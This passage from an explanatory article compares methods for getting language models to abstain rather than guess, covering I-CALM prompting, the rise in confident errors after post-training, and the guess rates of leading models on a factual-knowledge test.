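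Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM on PopQA with a simple alternative that ranks answers by the model's stated confidence and shows only the top ones, as many as I-CALM showed. Because both methods show the same number of answers, any difference in how many are correct comes from the order and quality of the answers. The counts of correct answers are calculated from the published error rates.

| Model | Answers per 100 questions | Correct with I-CALM | Correct with a confidence threshold |
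|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56 | 36 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71 | 48 | 47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45 | 22 | 19 |

I-CALM helped Llama, made almost no difference to Gemini, and with GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the threshold. Zong and colleagues report that abstention quality improved by 28.7% on average, but it fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini and rose by 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama. With I-CALM, the models withheld 12% to 20% of the answers they would have got right. When simply told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini withheld 53% of such answers, and Llama declined to answer almost every question.

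Zong and colleagues measure quality as the share of would-be errors that the model declines, minus the share of would-be correct answers that it declines. This score can rise without any improvement in the order. In the earlier example of a model that would get 50 of 100 questions wrong, the score is 0.2 with 10 abstentions, 0.6 with 50 and 0.2 with 90, all with the same order. They also found that the results for all their GPT-5 mini prompts fell near a single curve relating the error rate to the abstention rate, as expected if the prompts mostly shifted the threshold.

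With all the elements in place, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions. It answered 76% without the announced points, 68% without the principles, and only 25% without the confidence rating. Adding an abstention reward and then the principles lowered the error rate for both rare and common subjects, with a larger reduction for rare ones.

The model did not use the points to calculate when to answer. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which should have moved the threshold from 70% to above 99%, but the error rate when answering stayed at about 42%. Offering 40 points for abstaining instead did make the model more cautious, but it still gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right, even though answering could never have scored better than abstaining.

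### More confident errors after post-training

Post-training can also make a confidence threshold less reliable. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, before and after post-training. The prompts asked for a name and did not invite abstention. The researchers measured confidence as an average of the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, and counted an answer as confident at 95% or more. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

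| Model | Confident errors, before | Confident errors, after | Share of confident answers that were wrong, before | Same share, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common and confident correct answers 1.7 to 3.6 times as common, so the models grew more confident in general. The last two columns show the practical change for someone who trusts any answer with confidence above 95%.

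It is less clear whether post-training made the order worse. If we treat confident answers as the ones a model would choose to give, the counts in the main results imply that sensitivity (d′) fell in three of the models and rose in two, while those in an appendix breakdown imply that it fell in every model listed. The two sets of counts are also inconsistent on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy, so the only reliable finding is the large increase in confident errors.

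A stricter threshold would not have removed many of these errors. When Huang and colleagues discarded the least confident fifth of the confident answers from two of the finished models, accuracy rose only from 75% to 78% for Mistral and from 74% to 79% for Qwen.

They also followed Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published each stage of its post-training. Confident errors rose from 63 before post-training to 258 after fine-tuning on examples, 621 after preference training and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 4% to 8%, 12% and then 13% over the same stages.

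The chat format explains part of the increase in confident errors after post-training. Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors before post-training. Afterwards, it made 637 in its usual chat format and 108 when given plain questions. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the weights. That explanation fits Mistral better than Llama, since 864 of Mistral's 1,630 confident errors remained without the chat format.

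In PopQA, confident errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 monthly page views. Huang and colleagues also checked how highly each model ranked the first piece of the correct answer when it made a confident error. The median rank was sixth for Mistral and fifth for Qwen on TriviaQA, which they use to represent common facts, and 42nd and 16th on the more obscure facts of PopQA. Many errors about common facts may therefore be failures to retrieve partly learned facts, while for obscure facts abstention is often the only good reply. The comparison is rough because the two question sets differ in more than popularity.

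Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to DPO, which keeps rewarding a wider gap between the preferred and the rejected reply, however wide it already is. They limit the gap, and set the limit lower where the starting model was uncertain. This mainly prevents the damage done by prolonged training. With Mistral, it reduced confident errors by only 2% compared with ordinary DPO after one pass through the training data, but by 35% after eight. Accuracy after eight passes was also higher, at 47.6% instead of 43.8%.

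### Guess rates of the leading models

Leading models still differ greatly in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, which runs the AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) a guess rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

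The guess rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so the number of wrong answers in the whole test also depends on accuracy. A model with Astra's guess rate would give 24 wrong answers per hundred questions if it were 60% accurate, and 41 if it were 30% accurate.

A model can therefore guess more and still be wrong less often when it answers. Kili Technology's 2026 company blog post *Kimi K3's Benchmarks and Hallucinations* reports that the accuracy of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on this test rose by 13 points while its guess rate rose by 12 points to 51%. If accuracy had risen from 30% to 43%, for example, wrong answers would have increased from 27 to 29 per hundred questions, but the share of its answers that were wrong would have fallen from 48% to 40%.

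These averages do not show where any model stops answering as questions get harder. Claude Opus 5.5's 50% could come from the pattern of either model A or model B in the birth-year example. Gemini 4 Argon's low rate could mean that it is very good at recognizing what it doesn't know, or that it declines many questions it could have answered.
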